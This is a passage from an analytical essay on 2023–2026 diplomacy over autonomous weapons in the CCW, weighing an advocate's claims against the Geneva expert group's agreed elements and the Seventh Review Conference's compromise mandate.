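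This last series is the best evidence that support is growing, and almost all of it dates from after Connolly made her claim. Governments also moved from expressing a general preference to supporting a particular text, which commits them to more.

She also made the narrower claim that most states taking part in the Geneva talks want binding rules, and the count of 70 parties comes close to confirming it. Support is weaker among the states that speak most. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 most active countries in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. All these tallies divide governments into supporters and the rest, but SIPRI (2025) found that national positions are more nuanced than the public debate suggests.

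### Negotiating without the objectors

If a majority of states want a treaty, they could in principle write one without the states that object, as governments have done for three other weapons. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to draft a ban outside the UN, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. After CCW parties failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, Norway began a similar process in 2007, and states adopted a treaty in Dublin the next year.

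The nuclear ban instead went through the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to convene a negotiating conference. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty. An Assembly process on autonomous weapons would bring in the states that have not joined the CCW. A process outside the UN would let its organisers set the terms of participation, giving governments opposed to its aim less opportunity to weaken the text.

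The campaign's August 2026 briefing describes another route, which begins inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, now at least 65 parties, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that are ready to negotiate would be enough. However, Brazil's joint statement in September 2026, which 47 countries supported, proposed negotiations "within the CCW" and working "towards a consensus outcome", so some of those governments might refuse to outvote other parties. The majority rule also applies only to convening the conference. Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and because states adopted the convention by consensus, objectors could demand consensus again.

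The main objection to going ahead with a treaty without the states that don't support it is that it would not bind the countries that matter most. Russia opposed the 2025 resolution and Türkiye abstained, and their companies make the two loitering munitions that Connolly named in 2022 as systems of concern. The least encouraging precedent is the nuclear ban treaty, which had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

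Campaigners reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon, so that even governments that haven't joined become reluctant to use, buy or sell it. The history of cluster munitions partly supports this. The United States never joined the treaty banning them, but Textron, its last manufacturer of the weapons, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them and blamed the political environment for blocking export approvals. The stigma did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023. Stigma doesn't always restrain a treaty's members either. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

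Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines. People can recognise a mine and the injuries it causes, but a drone in autonomous mode can look exactly like one under an operator's control. The campaign argues more modestly in its briefing that states that still value international law should protect its norms even if others refuse. This argument does not depend on shaming outsiders. Such a treaty would at least bind its members, which could include countries with substantial arms industries. According to Article 36, the NATO members Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands had supported the call for a binding instrument by July 2024.

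## Consensus in Geneva and the missed 2026 deadline

Governments have not taken any of these outside routes, and the talks remain in Geneva. In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Connolly writes that "a small group of highly militarised states have consistently blocked meaningful progress" there and have used the consensus rule to dilute reports. Dilution is fairly easy to check by comparing the drafts with the report that states adopted. Establishing who blocked a negotiation is harder, because consensus meetings take no votes and their records often omit the objectors' names.

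### The mandate she called weak

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Connolly's article has "prejudicing", but the official text, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted for a later meeting, has "prejudging". The elements could include a definition or a list of precautions, and the group did not have to draft them as treaty articles. The instrument could be a protocol or a political document, and the words "without prejudging its nature" kept the group from choosing between them.

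Connolly called this "weak and without ambition". She quoted the campaign's assessment that it was "a long-winded way of saying that the Group will continue to gather ideas" and far from a negotiation.

Other governments read the same words more generously. The United States told the UN in 2024 that the mandate pointed the group clearly towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". The Dutch disarmament mission, whose ambassador chaired the group, noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the group had never before had a three-year mandate. The parties had also asked the group to finish early if possible, preferably before the end of 2025.

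### Three years on one text

The group needed all three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text at the second session of 2024, combining proposals that states had made at the first session and in the months between. The group then revised the text for two years. In den Bosch told the committee that prepared the Review Conference that the group had held thirty days of formal meetings, ten in each year, and numerous informal consultations. His remarks appear in an automatically generated transcript of the committee's meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

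In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries, quoted by Automated Decision Research, that called the draft text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" even though it was still a work in progress. The countries also submitted the statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, that meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

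The agreement on the draft was provisional. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets a government accept one paragraph in the hope of getting another, but it also lets any government reopen the whole draft in the last week.

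The final session began on 31 August 2026, and the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also insisted on narrowing the text from international law in general to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. Austria's delegate told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

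Connolly's account of dilution fits the 2026 session well. The Swiss and Panamanian delegates regretted the omissions, as did Human Rights Watch and Austria, whose complaints might be expected because both want a treaty. Even Italy, which praised the result, said it had started with higher ambitions.

A good deal survived in the agreed elements, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They define an autonomous weapon much as Connolly does, and exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. Responsibility stays with people, and states should operate such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and make it possible to stop or disable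 the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The text therefore includes one of Connolly's three requirements for meaningful human control, the limits on duration, area and scale. It also includes something close to a second, understandability, since In den Bosch said that the measures rest on a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects can be understood. The third, predictability, is no longer an express requirement. The ban on targeting people is missing, and what remains of the ban on uncontrollable weapons covers systems that could not comply with humanitarian law anyway. France nevertheless told the preparatory committee that the report confirmed the two-tier approach, but the ICRC wrote in a working paper that states had only repeated general principles of humanitarian law, without agreeing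 on what to prohibit or restrict.

This record counts against part of what Connolly wrote in 2024. The group did much more than gather ideas. It agreed on a characterisation of the weapons, which the US delegate said had long eluded it, and in den Bosch called the elements the product of "sustained negotiation and compromise". Connolly was right that the mandate would not lead the group to choose a legal instrument. But readers who relied on her article would not have expected Russia and the United States to accept an agreed text on human control two years later.

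### Why some governments defend consensus

The preparatory committee met the week after the GGE finished, and several governments used the report to argue for the consensus rule that Connolly blames. China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to all and reached by consensus. India said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that any instrument should take everyone's concerns into account. South Korea wanted all the major states involved so that the rules would be practical and effective. Japan asked for rules that could win consensus, in a forum whose 128 parties include the major players.

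Connolly would not count all of these states as blockers, and their case is serious. Weapons law restrains armies only if the governments that command them accept it, and a government is more likely to accept a text that it helped to write. Australia wants to settle how existing law applies before writing new law, which fits the same approach because existing law already binds the major military powers. The September report gives this argument some support, because in it the United States, Russia, China and India all accepted that human control and judgement are needed to comply with humanitarian law. A treaty written without those four governments could have set a stricter standard, but it would not have recorded their agreement.

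However, a state can avoid an obligation without a veto, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞, so not every party to the convention has joined even a ban that passed by consensus. The United States could let others negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then stay out.

The veto protects countries from a less direct threat, the stigma that a widely joined treaty can bring on those outside it. India was fairly open about this. It wanted states to avoid stigmatising new technologies and warned against a parallel set of rules. Avoiding stigma is a real interest, but it is a weaker reason to stop other governments from negotiating than the fear of being outvoted on national defence would be.

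Connolly objects to "continued abuse" of the consensus rule, which suggests that she could accept the rule if states used it differently. She does not say what counts as abuse. A state that blocks a proposed rule because the rule would endanger its defence is using consensus as intended, but blocking the agenda of a meeting is harder to justify.

Some treaty supporters also want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, since competing forums could deepen the divisions. Panama was less willing to wait, saying that if the group has no mandate to negotiate, it should meet for five days at most and states should look at the convention's majority procedure for convening a conference.

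### The case for non-binding rules

The United States has promoted the most developed alternative to a treaty, a declaration of best practices for all military AI, drawn from Pentagon policy. Its State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument because states still disagreed on basic questions. According to the magazine's summary, the department also feared that a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that complied.

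A US working paper of 4 November 2026 went further and proposed a non-binding document on autonomous weapons themselves. According to 日本時事新聞, the working paper argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

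Ratification does delay treaties. States adopted the laser protocol in 1995, and it entered into force only in 1998. A non-binding document avoids that delay, but the US timetable would lose much of the time saved, because it allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version. Supporters of a treaty wanted a draft protocol two years earlier.

The argument about revision is stronger, since rules on how to test a machine-learning system could be out of date within a few years. But a protocol could contain the general duties and leave technical detail to guidelines that are easier to change, and Switzerland told the preparatory committee that it was open to this combination. The objection that a treaty hampers only those who comply also applies to guidelines.

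Connolly replies that powerful states use declarations as a distraction and can drop them without breaking any law. The American reversal on military AI in the General Assembly gives her some support, although the parallel is loose because a vote is not a commitment. States can also leave treaties, as the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban show, but they must give formal notice and wait for the withdrawal to take effect. Her reply is weakest on timing. Soldiers are already using weapons with autonomous functions, and guidelines that armies followed from 2027 could prevent harm that would occur before a protocol came into force in 2031.

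### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that they wanted an expert group to negotiate a protocol in three sessions during 2027. The proposal contained no specific bans and took the GGE's agreed elements as the starting point. The seven argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion first.

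On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a slower version. It gave negotiators until 2028 to complete a draft protocol, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). He and the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, then began closed consultations with the missions in Geneva.

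Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
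| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029; report to the Review Conference of 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November. The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration, and did not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not record who objected or why. Talks on autonomous weapons ran past the scheduled end on Friday into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

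Under the resulting mandate, the GGE must draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law for autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. Its report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September.

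Thöni told AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). He expected the group to work out which weapons humanitarian law allows states to ban and which they could regulate. Under its 2021 mandate, the group already had to "elaborate" possible measures, so the choice of verb matters less than it seems. The object changed to elements of an instrument in 2023 and is now the instrument itself. This is progress, but the group has received a slightly stronger task only every two or three years since 2021 and still has no authority to conclude a treaty.

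The compromise combined Schialer's proposed deadline with the number of meeting days in the American proposal. The group will meet for twenty days over two years. The seven states had wanted more days than that for 2027 alone. The group had needed thirty days to produce the elements, and it lost some of the most widely supported ones at the end.

Press reports suggest that this was the blocking Connolly described. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language, and that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction over the years. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swiss news report that names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate and says that nearly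 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban. The final document does not name the countries that objected, but there is little doubt about these two because both had already stated their positions publicly. Under majority voting, Schialer's proposal or something like it would very probably have passed.

The treaty's supporters also had a veto, and could have rejected a mandate without the word "negotiate". But the old mandate was expiring, so without agreement the CCW would have had no group working on these weapons. Russia and the United States both say that the CCW is the right place for the subject, and a collapse would have strengthened the case for taking it elsewhere. That may be why the two countries accepted a text that still allows for a binding protocol.

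Diplomats and campaigners judged the result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" that did not really open the way to a binding instrument, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians in danger. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

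Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Guterres leaves office that December, and the next GGE session begins on 1 March 2027. The group must agree on its report by consensus, so it can recommend a binding protocol in 2028 only if the states that refused to "negotiate" one in 2026 allow it.
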